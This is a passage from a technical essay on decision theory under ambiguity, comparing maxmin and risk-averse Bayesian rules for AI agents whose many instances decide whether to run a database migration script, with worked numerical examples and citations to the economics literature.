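The weights then no longer matter, and the prior only determines which possibilities are in the set. If the agent thought there was a one in a million chance that the contractor was careless, rather than one in seven, it would turn cautious at 446 customers instead of 63, but the limit would still be −0.31.

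The worst case depends on what the instances share. With the contractor's scripts, it is a fault rate of 40%, so for small α the limit agrees with maxmin over fault rates from 5% to 40%. With one script for everyone, the worst case is that the script has a fault, and the limit is −2. Maxmin also gives −2 if its range of fault probabilities includes 1, even though the Bayesian assigns a fault a probability of 0.1.

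Adding doubt about the probability of that one fault doesn't help. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the chance is 5% or 40%, again with weights of 6/7 and 1/7. All N outcomes depend on whether the script has a fault, so only the average chance of 10% enters the agent's expected utility. The contractor's 40% could become the worst case because it would show up as a frequency across many separate scripts, but a single script shared by everyone has no fault rate for data to reveal. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives a foundation for the smooth model in cases like the contractor's, where the agent believes that data could reveal the true odds.

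So concave utility over the total can't generally replace maxmin with a narrower set. A modeller can choose α to make the two match at one rollout size. With 100 customers, α = 0.0113 gives the shared script a value of −0.2 per customer, the same as maxmin with an upper end of 0.4. With 1,000 customers, maxmin still gives −0.2, but the CARA agent's value falls to −1.80. If the upper end is 0.2, a maxmin agent runs the script at every N, while every CARA agent refuses it once N is large enough.

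The tilt also depends on the action. An agent with α = 0.1 that considers running the script for ten customers acts as if the chance of a fault were 0.69 and then adds the penalty. For five customers, that probability is 0.33. If the agent has nothing else at stake and someone offers it insurance that costs 2 and pays 10 in case of a fault, the probability falls to 0.04, because a buyer of insurance is worse off when the script works. A developer therefore cannot predict the CARA agent's choices by attributing a single pessimistic belief to it. A maxmin agent's least favourable prior also changes with the action, but it always comes from the same set.

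### One worst case or many?

A maxmin agent can apply its rule to a whole policy or separately within each instance, and the results may differ even without any uncertainty about the world.

Suppose the bold action gives 3 in deployment and −1 in a test, and that one test and one deployment will certainly happen. The bold policy gains 3 − 1 = 2 for sure. An instance that doesn't know where it is might instead let t be the probability that it is in the test, and value the bold action at

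3 × (1 − t) − t = 3 − 4t.

The instance refuses if its set of priors includes any t above 3/4, because the worst case is then negative. Both instances reason the same way, so together they give up a certain gain of 2.

The mistake is to treat location uncertainty as ambiguity about the total. A range for t can make sense if the agent doesn't know how many tests there are. With 100 deployed instances and between 100 and 400 tests, the bold policy yields between 200 and −100, so a maxmin agent has a good reason to refuse it. But that is uncertainty about the world, and it affects the total only because each test subtracts 1.

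The same problem can arise with a shared unknown. Suppose nobody knows whether an old program stored dates day first or month first, but it used the same order everywhere. The company writes two versions of a script and sends each to half its customers. One version gains 3 if the day comes first and loses 1 otherwise, and the other gains 3 if the month comes first and loses 1 otherwise. If every instance runs the version it receives, each pair of customers with different versions gains 2 in total, whichever order the program used.

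Now suppose the agent's probability for "day first" can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. An instance that considers only its own version finds a worst case of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and refuses, whichever version it has. Half of the instances are planning for the day to come first and the other half for the month, but these assumptions can't both be true.

Taking the minimum separately for each instance and adding up the results can never give more than taking one minimum for the total:

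sum over instances of min over P of E_P[x_i] ≤ min over P of E_P[sum of x_i].

The two sides are equal when the same prior is the least favourable for every instance. This is true in the original database example, where a high chance of a fault is bad for everyone, so you can't tell from that example which of the two calculations an agent uses. A developer who wants an agent's caution to reflect the policy's consequences should have the agent take the minimum once, over the total.

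### Departing from the plan

The two versions of the script also illustrate a wider objection to maxmin, which is that information can leave an instance worse off. Before an instance looks at its version, it is equally likely to have either, and running the script gains 1 on average under every prior. After it looks, it refuses to run the script, whichever version it finds. If it foresaw this, it would give up almost 1 to avoid looking.

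No Bayesian prior leads a risk-neutral instance to refuse both versions. It would have to think the chance of "day first" is below 1/4 to refuse one and above 3/4 to refuse the other.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's usual choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd. Their examples include this aversion to information and a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how something irrelevant can affect a choice. Someone draws a ball, tells you it isn't yellow, and asks whether you want to bet on red or black.

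Suppose a maxmin agent will win a prize if the ball is yellow, whichever color it bets on. Before the draw, it plans to bet on black, since it would then win with a known probability of 2/3, while with a bet on red it might win with a probability of only 1/3. Without the prize for yellow, it plans to bet on red, because there might be no black balls. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the prize can't affect what it wins. If it updates every prior in its set, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black may be 0, so it now prefers red with or without the prize. An agent that was offered the prize must therefore either abandon its plan to bet on black or base its bet on a prize it has already missed.

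Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defends ambiguity aversion by arguing that strange behaviour such as refusing information reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. An agent that knows it would drop a good plan after hearing some news has a sensible reason not to listen. But this defence doesn't help an instance that can't avoid seeing which script it has. Hill (2020) argues instead that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version doesn't conflict with ambiguity aversion.

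A third reply restricts which sets of priors the agent may use. In 2003, Epstein and Schneider described "rectangular" sets, with which a maxmin agent keeps to its plans as long as the order in which information arrives is fixed. To make the set rectangular in the two-version example, the agent would have to allow the probability of "day first" to be 0.2 for instances with one version and 0.8 for instances with the other. Running the script would then have a worst case of −0.2 from the beginning, and the agent would plan to refuse. Its plan and action would agree, but only because it had admitted priors under which the date format is correlated with the version an instance receives. The company knows that the two are unrelated, and the agent would lose the certain gain.

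For an AI agent, as for the absent-minded driver, it seems better to choose the policy once and then follow it. Under such a policy the instances run both versions, and learning which one they have changes nothing. In practice, though, an instance that reasons afresh about its own case may still persuade itself to abandon the policy.

A CARA Bayesian that values the total and updates its prior by Bayes' rule has no such temptation, because it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Neither does an agent with multiplier preferences when every bet is on unknowns without agreed odds. But a risk-averse instance that considers only its own customer can turn down a guaranteed overall gain, as in the earlier example of a script that speeds up 60 databases and slows down 40.

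## Payoffs for which the two rules recommend different actions

When the CARA agent with α = 0.1 and the maxmin agent both refuse to run a script, it makes little practical difference which one a company has deployed. But it is easy to find payoffs for which only one of them acts, and sometimes that is the CARA agent, which is Bayesian.

### Small bets and large ones

With one script for everyone, and the Bayesian's chance of a fault still at 0.1, the agents value running it as follows, per customer:

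| Agent | 9 customers | 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Maxmin, upper end 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maxmin, upper end 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With nine customers or fewer, the CARA agent runs the script, but a maxmin agent with an upper end of 0.4 refuses. With ten or more, the CARA agent refuses, but a maxmin agent with an upper end of 0.3 runs the script regardless of the number of customers.

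The CARA agent treats an increase in stakes the same way whether it comes from more customers or from larger gains and losses for each one. One customer who could gain 10 or lose 20 is the same bet as ten ordinary customers who share a script, so the agent refuses. If each customer's gain and loss were a tenth as large, it would run the script for up to 93 customers. The maxmin agent's choice depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on the size of the stakes. If a fault caused a loss of 1 instead of 2, it would run the script whenever the upper end of the probability range for a fault was below one half.

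The CARA agent accepts small bets because its utility curve is nearly straight over a short distance. A standard approximation, which Marinacci extends to ambiguity, takes the average payoff and subtracts half of α times the variance. When N customers share one fault, the average is 0.7N and the variance 0.81N², so the certainty equivalent is roughly

0.7N − 0.0405N².

When the stakes are small enough, the squared term is negligible, and the sign of the average determines whether the risk-averse agent takes the bet. The maxmin agent's value is its worst-case average, −0.2N, which is negative however small the bet is.

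This approximation is too inaccurate to find where the agent turns cautious, though. It puts the last bold rollout at 17 customers, but the exact answer is nine. The formula is exact for a CARA agent when outcomes follow a bell curve, but the variance doesn't distinguish a rare large loss from a rare large gain. The next term in the series, which accounts for skewness, is −0.00324N³. Including it moves the switch to between nine and ten customers, as in the exact calculation.

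A maxmin agent may refuse both sides of the same bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the script has a fault, and the agent has nothing else at stake. If the agent's probabilities for a fault range from 0.05 to 0.4, it buys tickets only at prices below 0.05 and sells them only at prices above 0.4, so it does nothing at prices in between. Dow and Werlang proved a result of this kind in 1992. In Marinacci's version, a maxmin agent stays out of the market exactly when the price lies between the asset's lowest and highest average payoffs.

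The CARA agent with a prior of 0.1 trades at every price except 0.1. It sells about eight tickets at a price of 0.2 and about one at 0.11. Making it more risk-averse by multiplying α by ten would cut these sales to a tenth but not to zero, whereas maxmin can stop an agent from betting at all.

This contrast depends on the utility curve being smooth. The function that counts gains at face value and multiplies losses by five has a kink at zero, and an agent with that function refuses the script even for one customer with tiny stakes. But it refuses at tiny stakes only if the kink is exactly at the agent's current total. If the agent is already sure of gaining 10 from other work, a small loss no longer takes its total below zero, and it runs the script for up to 39 customers. A sure gain from elsewhere wouldn't affect the maxmin agent's choice.

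### Odds that everyone knows

Halevy and Feltkamp propose a thought experiment to distinguish their account of Ellsberg's urns from maxmin. They add a third urn, whose mix of red and black balls comes from a lottery with known odds that favours neither colour. In the extreme version, a fair coin decides whether all 100 balls are red or all are black. You bet before you learn the result.

For a bet on one ball, the maxmin agent treats this urn exactly like the one with 50 balls of each colour. The chance of winning is one half, and nothing about it is unknown. A Bayesian who is betting on two draws sees an important difference, because with the coin-toss urn both bets win or both lose:

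| Urn | Chance of winning nothing in two draws | Value to a Bayesian with square-root utility | Value to a risk-neutral maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 red, 50 black | 1/4 | $73 | $100 |
| Unknown mix | 1/3 | $65 | $80 |
| All red or all black, by a coin toss | 1/2 | $50 | $100 |

The Bayesian here considers every mix in the unknown urn equally likely, and the maxmin agent allows any chance of a win from 0.4 to 0.6. Of the last two urns, the Bayesian prefers the one with unknown odds to the known lottery that makes the two draws identical. The maxmin agent prefers the known lottery because it dislikes only unknown odds.

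The last column holds only for an agent that is risk-neutral about the total. A maxmin agent with square-root utility would also value two bets on the coin-toss urn at $50, because it applies its utility function to known odds just as a Bayesian does.

People don't clearly follow either rule. Halevy and Feltkamp cite a 1976 experiment by Yates and Zukowski in which the lottery made every mix equally likely. On average, participants put the highest price on the 50–50 urn and the lowest on the unknown one, with the lottery urn in between. Someone following maxmin would price the lottery urn the same as the 50–50 urn, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior would price it the same as the unknown urn. But these are averages across participants, so some participants could have been following one rule and some the other.

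For a script version of the lottery urn, suppose the company has ten scripts and everyone knows that exactly one is faulty. A computer picks one at random and sends it to all 100 customers. The chance of a fault is then 0.1, so the maxmin agent's range shrinks to that number. It values the rollout at 70 and runs the script, even if it refused earlier, when its range went up to 0.4. The CARA agent was already using 0.1, so it values the rollout at −177 both before and after learning how the script was chosen.

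The CARA agent would change its decision if the script were picked at random separately for each customer. The odds for any one customer would be the same, but the agent's certainty equivalent would rise from −177 to 66. The maxmin agent would value the rollout at 70 in either case. So a company that wants a cautious agent to act should publish the odds if the agent follows maxmin, and should avoid making all its customers depend on the same script if the agent is a risk-averse Bayesian.

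Real software rarely comes with odds this reliable. A vendor's published fault rate of 10% is an estimate, and the vendor's method may be wrong. A maxmin agent that doubts the method can reasonably consider a range of fault rates around the published figure, and it may keep refusing.

### Evidence that stays inside the range

When eight customers share the script and the chance of a fault is 0.1, the CARA agent values the rollout at 1.06 and runs it. If a warning appears in the test log, the chance of a fault rises to 0.15 by Bayes' rule, because faulty scripts produce this warning 27% of the time and sound ones 17% of the time. The value of the rollout then falls to −1.18, and the agent refuses to run it.

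If a maxmin agent plans for a fixed range of chances from 0.05 to 0.3, it values the rollout at 0.8 both before and after the warning, because 0.15 was already in that range. If the upper end were fixed at 0.4, the agent would refuse the rollout both times.

The Bayesian agent changes its action only if the evidence moves its probability of a fault across a threshold, which depends on the number of customers, N. The threshold is 12.2% for eight customers. For five it is about 19%, so the same warning would not change the agent's action. With 100 customers the agent refuses with or without a warning, and only extraordinary evidence that the script is sound would change that.

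Some evidence changes only the maxmin agent's action. A longer record with the same share of faults can narrow that agent's range of probabilities enough that it accepts what it had refused, while a Bayesian whose estimate stays at 0.1 acts as before. Marinacci illustrates this with two coins, one that people have flipped many times with about as many heads as tails, and one that nobody has tested. A Bayesian may consider heads equally likely with either coin and be indifferent between them, even though the evidence about the tested coin is much better.

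A fixed range makes sense if it represents an instruction, such as a company rule to plan for any fault rate up to 30%. If it represents what the agent believes, the agent ought to update it, usually by applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. After the warning, the range from 0.05 to 0.3 becomes roughly 0.08 to 0.41, and the maxmin agent also refuses. It is now more sensitive than the CARA agent, because it would switch on a warning only 1.17 times as likely with a faulty script as with a sound one, while the CARA agent needs a ratio of about 1.25.

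So the insensitivity to evidence comes from fixing the set, not from maxmin itself. Very wide sets are an exception. If the agent's range includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to a fault, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at 1 unless a test gives a result that a faulty script could never produce. The agent therefore keeps refusing after any number of clean tests.

Another method, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the priors under which the observation was most probable, which can make the agent change its mind too easily. Suppose the priors for a fault range from 0.05 to 0.4 and the log contains no warning. The prior of 0.05 fits that observation best, so the agent discards the others and updates to a chance of about 0.04. The value it assigns to the script rises from −0.2 to 0.87 per customer, even though most faulty scripts would also have produced a log with no warning. If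 the agent had updated every prior, the upper end would have fallen only to 0.37, and it would still have refused.

Updating every prior can also make an agent more cautious no matter what it learns. In the date script example, each instance refused as soon as it saw which of the two versions it had.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when it is legitimate to calculate the worst case after seeing the data. In Lim's example, an official considers a policy whose expected benefit is 0 under every prior in the set. Before a study is run, the worst-case expected loss from approving the policy whatever the study finds is 0. If the worst case is instead calculated after the study, the worst-case losses average 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the data point to the correct one of two possible results. Better data therefore make the policy look worse, even though the official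 would approve it whatever the data showed.

This is because the official assumes one prior after good news and a different one after bad news, and the two together can violate the condition that the expected benefit is 0. Instances with different versions of the date script contradict each other in the same way.

Lim proves that this inconsistency disappears when the agent's doubts lie entirely within groups of possibilities that the data can't tell apart and no assumption links the doubts in one group to those in another. The date scripts don't meet this condition, because the probability of "day first" must be the same for both versions. The theorem assumes that every prior assigns the same probabilities to the data, which is true of the version an instance receives but not of the warning in the log. Where the condition fails, Lim recommends planning in advance, which for an AI agent means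 working out the worst case for the whole policy.

### All must succeed, or one is enough

In every script example so far, the total was a sum over customers. Suppose instead that two databases refer to each other's records, so converting only one is useless. The company earns a bonus if both conversions succeed, and a failure costs nothing. It can use an old tool that is known to succeed half the time or a new one with an unknown success rate. Given the rate, the conversions succeed or fail independently.

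With the old tool, both conversions succeed with probability 1/4. If the Bayesian considers every success rate for the new tool equally likely, the new tool succeeds at both with probability 1/3, the same as for drawing two red balls from the unknown urn. The Bayesian therefore chooses the new tool. A maxmin agent that allows rates from 0.4 to 0.6 plans for the lowest, 0.4. At that rate, both conversions succeed with probability 0.16, so the agent chooses the old tool.

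Risk aversion doesn't affect the choice here because the company either gets the bonus or doesn't. Every Bayesian with this prior chooses the new tool, however concave its utility function.

Suppose the two databases are copies of each other and the company needs only one to succeed. The old tool achieves this with probability 3/4. The new tool achieves it with probability 2/3 according to the Bayesian and 0.64 in the worst case, so both agents choose the old tool.

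| What the bonus requires | Known rate of one half | Unknown rate, uniform prior | Unknown rate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 succeed | 25% | 33% | 16% |
| At least 1 of 2 succeeds | 75% | 67% | 64% |
| All 10 succeed | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| At least 6 of 10 succeed | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| At least 5 of 10 succeed | 62% | 55% | 37% |
| At least 1 of 10 succeeds | 99.9% | 90.9% | 99.4% |

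A shared success rate makes successes tend to occur together, which helps if the company needs all of them and hurts if it needs only one. For ten conversions, the Bayesian prefers the new tool, whose rate is unknown, whenever the bonus requires more than half to succeed. If the bonus requires all ten, the Bayesian would choose the new tool even over one known to succeed 78% of the time. The maxmin agent chooses the known rate in every row, because a low success rate reduces the chance of earning any of these bonuses.

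In the last row, the worst case gives a higher chance of success than the uniform prior because the maxmin agent's range goes no lower than 0.4. The uniform prior includes rates close to zero, at which even ten attempts may all fail.

Applying a concave utility function to the number of successes gives the wrong answer when the bonus requires success in every case. The average number of successes is the same with either tool, but the spread is wider with the new one, so an agent with this utility function would choose the old tool and give up a better chance of the bonus. The utility function has to apply to what the company gets from the whole rollout.

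### When the unknown can only help

In other arrangements the maxmin agent has nothing to fear from the unknown. Suppose each of two files can end up with either of two date formats, and the company doesn't mind which, as long as they match. If a tool produces one format with probability p, independently for each file, they match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is one half when p is one half and higher for any other p. With a uniform prior it averages 2/3, so the Bayesian prefers a tool with an unknown p to one known to produce each format half the time. If the maxmin agent's range for p includes one half, its worst case is also one half, so it is indifferent between the two tools. No prior could make an agent strictly prefer the known tool.

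Many people do strictly prefer the known option. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered 708 Americans the equivalent bet with urns, in which two balls of the same colour win $3. 55% preferred the urn with 50 balls of each colour, although the unknown urn could not have given them a lower chance of winning. A simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. When participants compared two ambiguous urns, they correctly chose the one with the more uneven mix, and they then avoided the unknown urn as strongly as other participants did. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself.

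The shared unknown can also reduce risk, if what is good for one instance is bad for another. In *Testing ambiguity theories with a mean-preserving design* (Yang and Yao, 2017), people drew twice from an urn of red and white balls. They won 50 yuan if the first ball was red and another 50 if the second was white. A surplus of red balls raises the chance of winning on the first draw and lowers it equally on the second, so the average payoff is 50 yuan whatever the mix. An urn with only one colour pays 50 yuan every time, and an even mix is the riskiest.

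With ten balls and every mix equally likely, the unknown urn pays nothing with probability 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the even mix. Every risk-averse Bayesian with this prior therefore chooses the unknown urn, the reverse of the usual choice in Ellsberg's experiment. A risk-neutral maxmin agent is indifferent because the average payoff is the same for every mix, and a risk-averse one never prefers the even mix. Here too, many people violated these predictions. Yang and Yao put the share at 27% to 52% of participants, depending on the treatment, even when they count everyone who is risk-neutral as consistent.

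An agent that avoided the option with unknown odds in these two experiments would be following neither rule. Telling an agent to avoid unknown odds is different from telling it to plan for the worst odds, and is a worse instruction when the worst odds are no worse than the known alternative.

### When the unknown changes only the spread

If the unknown changes a bet's risk but not its average payoff, a risk-averse Bayesian may dislike the mixtures it should prefer under Halevy and Feltkamp's main theorem, as their own counterexample shows.

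In software terms, suppose all databases are the same type, either S or T with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Clean-up routine F saves 2 or 3 hours on each database if the type is S, and 1 or 4 hours if it is T, with even odds in both cases. Routine K saves 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours with equal probability, whatever the type. K has the same odds as a coin toss between F and a routine with F's savings for the two types swapped. All three routines save an average of 2.5 hours per database.

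Two instances run the same routine on two databases. The company values the total hours saved, x, according to

- u(x) = x for totals up to 3,
- u(x) = (x + 3)/2 for totals between 3 and 5,
- u(x) = 4 for totals of 5 or more.

This function is concave, since each extra hour is worth 1 at first, then a half, then nothing.

With routine F on type S, the total is 4 with probability 1/4, 5 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4. The utilities are 3.5, 4 and 4, which average 3.875. On type T the total is 2, 5 or 8 with the same probabilities. The utilities are 2, 4 and 4, which average 3.5. The two types are equally likely, so F is worth

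(3.875 + 3.5)/2 = 3.6875.

With routine K there are 16 equally likely pairs of results:

| Total hours | Number of pairs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 4 |

K is therefore worth (2 + 6 + 10.5 + 40)/16 = 3.65625. The Bayesian prefers F, whose odds depend on the unknown type, to K, whose odds are known.

The theorem's proof doesn't work here because it requires the second replacement of F to add less expected utility than the first. On type T, replacing one of two uses of F with the safer bet that saves 2 or 3 hours raises expected utility from 3.5 to 3.625. Replacing the other raises it to 3.875, a gain twice as large. Concavity doesn't guarantee a smaller second gain when the replacement only removes risk.

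Another concave function reverses the choice between the same routines. If each of the first three hours is worth 1 and any further hours are worth nothing, F is worth 2.875 and K 2.9375, so the agent prefers K. Knowing that an agent is risk-averse is therefore not enough to predict its choice.

A risk-neutral maxmin agent would be indifferent between F and K, because both save five hours on average whatever the type. The comparison therefore gives the maxmin agent the Bayesian's original utility function and lets it consider any probability of type T. In the worst case for F, the type is T and F's expected utility is 3.5. K's expected utility is 3.65625 under every prior, so the maxmin agent chooses K. It would also choose K with a narrower set of priors, as long as the set included a probability of type T above 7/12.

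The difference for the Bayesian is only about 0.03, and a small change to the payoffs would reverse it. But it shows that a concave utility function over the total doesn't always favour known odds, even when the averages are equal and a shared unknown links the outcomes.

### The cases side by side

The maxmin agent is risk-neutral in every row except the last, where it has the Bayesian's utility function. The rows with scripts use the CARA agent with α = 0.1.

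| Payoffs | Concave Bayesian | Maxmin agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared script, 9 customers, upper end 0.4 | Runs it (0.03 per customer) | Refuses (−0.20) | The utility curve is nearly straight for small stakes |
| Shared script, 10 customers, upper end 0.3 | Refuses (−0.07 per customer) | Runs it (0.10) | Only the Bayesian responds to the size of the total |
| Shared script, 100 customers, known 10% chance of a fault | Refuses (−177) | Runs it (70) | The odds are known, but one fault would still affect everyone |
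| Shared script, 8 customers, chance of a fault rises from 10% to 15%, range fixed with upper end 0.3 | Switches to refusing (1.06 to −1.18) | Keeps running it (0.8) | The new estimate is still inside the range |
| Both of two conversions must succeed | Unknown rate (1/3 against 1/4) | Known rate (0.16 against 0.25) | Successes that come together help |
| One of two conversions is enough | Known rate (2/3 against 3/4) | Known rate (0.64 against 0.75) | Successes that come together are wasted |
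| Two results must match | Unknown odds (2/3 against 1/2) | Indifferent (1/2 against 1/2) | An uneven mix can only help |
| A different colour wins on each draw | Unknown mix | Indifferent (50 yuan either way) | The unknown has opposite effects on the two draws |
| The unknown changes only the spread of each bet | Routine with unknown odds (3.6875 against 3.65625) | Routine with known odds (3.5 against 3.65625) | Removing risk need not have diminishing benefits |

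## When the policy can randomise or limit how many instances act

In the examples so far, instances that saw the same input all ran the script or all left the database alone. A policy can also have only some of them run it. Each instance could choose at random, or the policy could use a detail of the input, such as the customer's account number, to pick out a few.

Randomising doesn't help a Bayesian with a single instance. If the instance runs the script with probability q, its expected utility is q times the expected utility of running it plus (1 − q) times the expected utility of leaving the database alone. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two expected utilities. The same is true if one coin toss decides for every instance at once.

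If each instance flips its own coin, some act and others don't, so the total falls between the two extremes. An agent with concave utility prefers a middling total to an even chance of a very good or a very bad one, so it can gain by splitting its instances.

For one instance, expected utility is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end. But using the same probability at several decision points introduces higher powers of q, as Tewolde and colleagues explain, and the resulting polynomial can peak in the middle. The absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p² has a squared term because the driver uses the same p at two exits.

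### Splitting the instances between two actions

In the earlier example, an old program stored every date in the same order, either day first or month first. Each instance can now choose which order to assume. A correct guess gains 1 and a wrong one gains nothing. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to day first. If a share f of N instances assumes day first, the total gain is fN with probability 0.9 and (1 − f)N with probability 0.1.

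Let the agent have CRRA utility x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is its relative risk aversion and the logarithm takes the place of this formula at γ = 1. Marginal utility, the value of a little more when the total is x, is then x^(−γ). Moving one instance from "month first" to "day first" adds 1 to the total in one state and takes 1 away in the other. At the best split these effects cancel:

0.9 × (fN)^(−γ) = 0.1 × ((1 − f)N)^(−γ).

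N drops out, which leaves

f/(1 − f) = 9^(1/γ).

For the logarithm the ratio is 9 to 1. At γ = 2 it is 3 to 1, and at γ = 10 it is only about 1.25 to 1. With 100 instances:

| Agent | Share assuming day first | Total if day first | Total if month first | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Logarithmic utility | 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| Relative risk aversion 2 | 0.75 | 75 | 25 | 70 |
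| Relative risk aversion 10 | 0.55 | 55 | 45 | 54 |
| Maxmin, every prior allowed | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The maxmin agent in the last row considers only the smaller of the two totals, which is largest when the totals are equal. As the Bayesian becomes more risk-averse, it moves towards the same even split and the average falls.

Only the Bayesian agent prefers the intermediate shares. A risk-neutral maxmin agent assigns every instance to "day first" if the lowest probability in its range is above one half, and splits them evenly if the range extends to both sides of one half. No range makes 0.75 its only best choice.

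These shares are for an agent that has nothing apart from this total. If the logarithmic agent also had 12.5 units from elsewhere, it would assign all 100 instances to "day first", because guessing wrong would no longer leave it with nothing.

A CARA agent aims for a fixed difference between the number of instances on each option, rather than a fixed share. With α = 0.1, that difference is about 22 more instances on "day first" than on "month first", since ln(9)/0.1 is 21.97. The agent therefore assigns every instance to "day first" when there are 21 or fewer, but splits 100 into 61 and 39, and 1,000 into 511 and 489.

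The formula also treats the share as exact, which isn't guaranteed when each instance randomises separately. If each of 100 instances assumes "day first" with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do so is about 1 in 38,000. The total could then be 0, which has a logarithmic utility of minus infinity. A policy that assumes "month first" only for account numbers ending in 7 avoids this if those accounts make up a tenth of the customers.

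### About five bold instances, however many there are

In the database example, leaving a database alone gains nothing in either state, so it can't make up for losses elsewhere. Splitting the instances only makes the bet smaller, but that is enough to change what the CARA agent does.

Suppose k instances run the script. One more would add 1 to the total if the script works and subtract 2 if it has a fault. With CARA utility, the extra instance stops being worthwhile when

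0.9 × e^(−αk) = 0.2 × e^(2αk), or k = ln(4.5)/(3α).

For α = 0.1, k is 5.01, so the agent prefers that about five instances run the script, whether the company deploys ten or a million. For α = 0.01, it would prefer about 50.

If each instance tosses its own coin, the number that run the script varies, and the agent aims a little lower. As N grows, the best average number approaches 4.3. The certainty equivalent of the total, with α = 0.1, depends on what the policy can do:

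| Policy | 10 instances | 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| All run the script | −0.68 | −177 |
| None runs it | 0 | 0 |
| Each runs it with the best probability | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| Exactly five run it | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The switch to full caution at ten instances therefore depends on all of them having to act alike. If the policy can single out five customers, the agent stops expanding the rollout but never becomes fully cautious. With seven or eight instances, it would rather run the script on every database than on none, but it would still prefer to leave a few out.

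Having each instance randomise separately does less well than setting an exact limit, because the number that run the script can come out too high or too low. When the average is 4.3, there is about a 1.4% chance that no instance runs it and about a 1.2% chance that ten or more do.

The best probability of running the script also depends on the number of *live* databases. With 100 of them, it is about 4.3%. It stays at 4.3% if another 900 instances are working on test copies, since their actions don't affect the total. An agent that divided its target number of runs by all 1,000 instances would run the script on fewer than one live database on average. It would be much worse to use 4.3% when there were really 1,000 live databases, because about 43 instances would run the script and the certainty equivalent of the rollout would be −72.

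Limiting how many instances act does not help the risk-neutral maxmin agent in this example. If k instances run the script, the worst-case average is k times that for one instance, so the agent does best when either all of them run it or none do. A few bold instances among many cautious ones would be some evidence of concave utility, although a company that first tries out scripts on a few customers would produce the same pattern.

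### An instance that takes the others as given

An instance might decide by asking what its own action adds, given what the others do. Suppose it values the total and has α = 0.1. If four others run the script, joining them raises the certainty equivalent from 1.91 to 2.01, so it joins. If five others do, joining lowers it from 2.01 to 1.91, so it refuses. An instance that reasons this way runs the script only if fewer than five others do.

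When ten instances must act alike, full caution is the best policy, but it fails this check for one-off changes because an instance that believed the other nine were cautious would gain 0.66 by running the script alone. When each instance flips its own coin, the best policy passes the check because each instance is indifferent between the two actions.

The danger is that identical instances reason identically. If each of 100 instances assumes the other 99 will refuse to run the script, each decides to be the only one that runs it, so all 100 do, and the total is worth −177. If each expects the others to run it, all of them refuse. In both cases, each instance chooses correctly given its belief about the others, but that belief is false because the others reason the same way.

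A policy chosen in advance doesn't have this problem. The instances need something that makes them differ, either a random draw or a detail of the input, and the policy has to specify how each one uses it. If their random numbers all come from the same seed, every instance gets the same draw and the hedge is lost.

### Betting on both colours

Halevy and Feltkamp explain behaviour in Ellsberg's experiment as a sensible policy for repeated draws, but they acknowledge that the freedom to mix actions undermines this explanation. In their main example, the bettor has to name the same colour every time. They note that a risk-averse bettor who could alternate between red and black on the unknown urn should prefer doing so to betting on the known urn.

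For example, if we bet on red in one draw and black in another, a mix of balls that hurts one bet helps the other, as in Yang and Yao's experiment. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of winning both bets is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of losing both. Under the uniform prior, each chance averages 1/6.

| Bets on two draws | Chance of $0 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $200 | Value with square-root utility |
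|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, same colour twice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $65 |
| Known urn | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $73 |
| Unknown urn, a fair coin picks each colour | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $73 |
| Unknown urn, one bet on each colour | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | $81 |

Alternating bets between the two colours does better than flipping a coin before each draw to choose a colour, which only matches betting on the known urn. With 50 bets on each colour over 100 draws, the unknown urn's mix of colours doesn't affect the average number of wins. The standard deviation is about 4 wins, compared with 5 for the known urn and 29 for betting on one colour throughout.

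So with the same prior and concave utility, a Bayesian avoids the unknown urn when all bets must be alike and seeks it out when they can differ. Halevy and Feltkamp conclude that someone who sticks to the simple rule isn't rational even when there really are many draws. A developer who relies on their result for an AI agent would need to know that the agent's instances can't divide the options among themselves.

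### What a coin does for a maxmin agent

A risk-neutral maxmin agent, unlike a Bayesian, may gain from flipping a coin to choose its action, even when only one instance acts. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used this in 1961 to criticise the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's problem. He argued that they have no reason to pay extra to bet on the known urn if they can bet on the unknown one and let a fair coin pick the colour.

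Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that there are two natural ways to value the coin toss. Let the chance of red be anything from 0.4 to 0.6:

- Look first at each possible ball. The coin matches a red ball half the time and a black ball half the time, so the toss is worth 0.5.
- Look first at each side of the coin. Heads leaves you with a bet on red and tails with a bet on black. Each has a worst case of 0.4, so the toss is worth 0.4.

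The two calculations give the maxmin agent different answers because one takes a single minimum for the whole plan, while the other takes a separate minimum after each side of the coin. A Bayesian gets the same answer from both because it averages over the coin and the ball.

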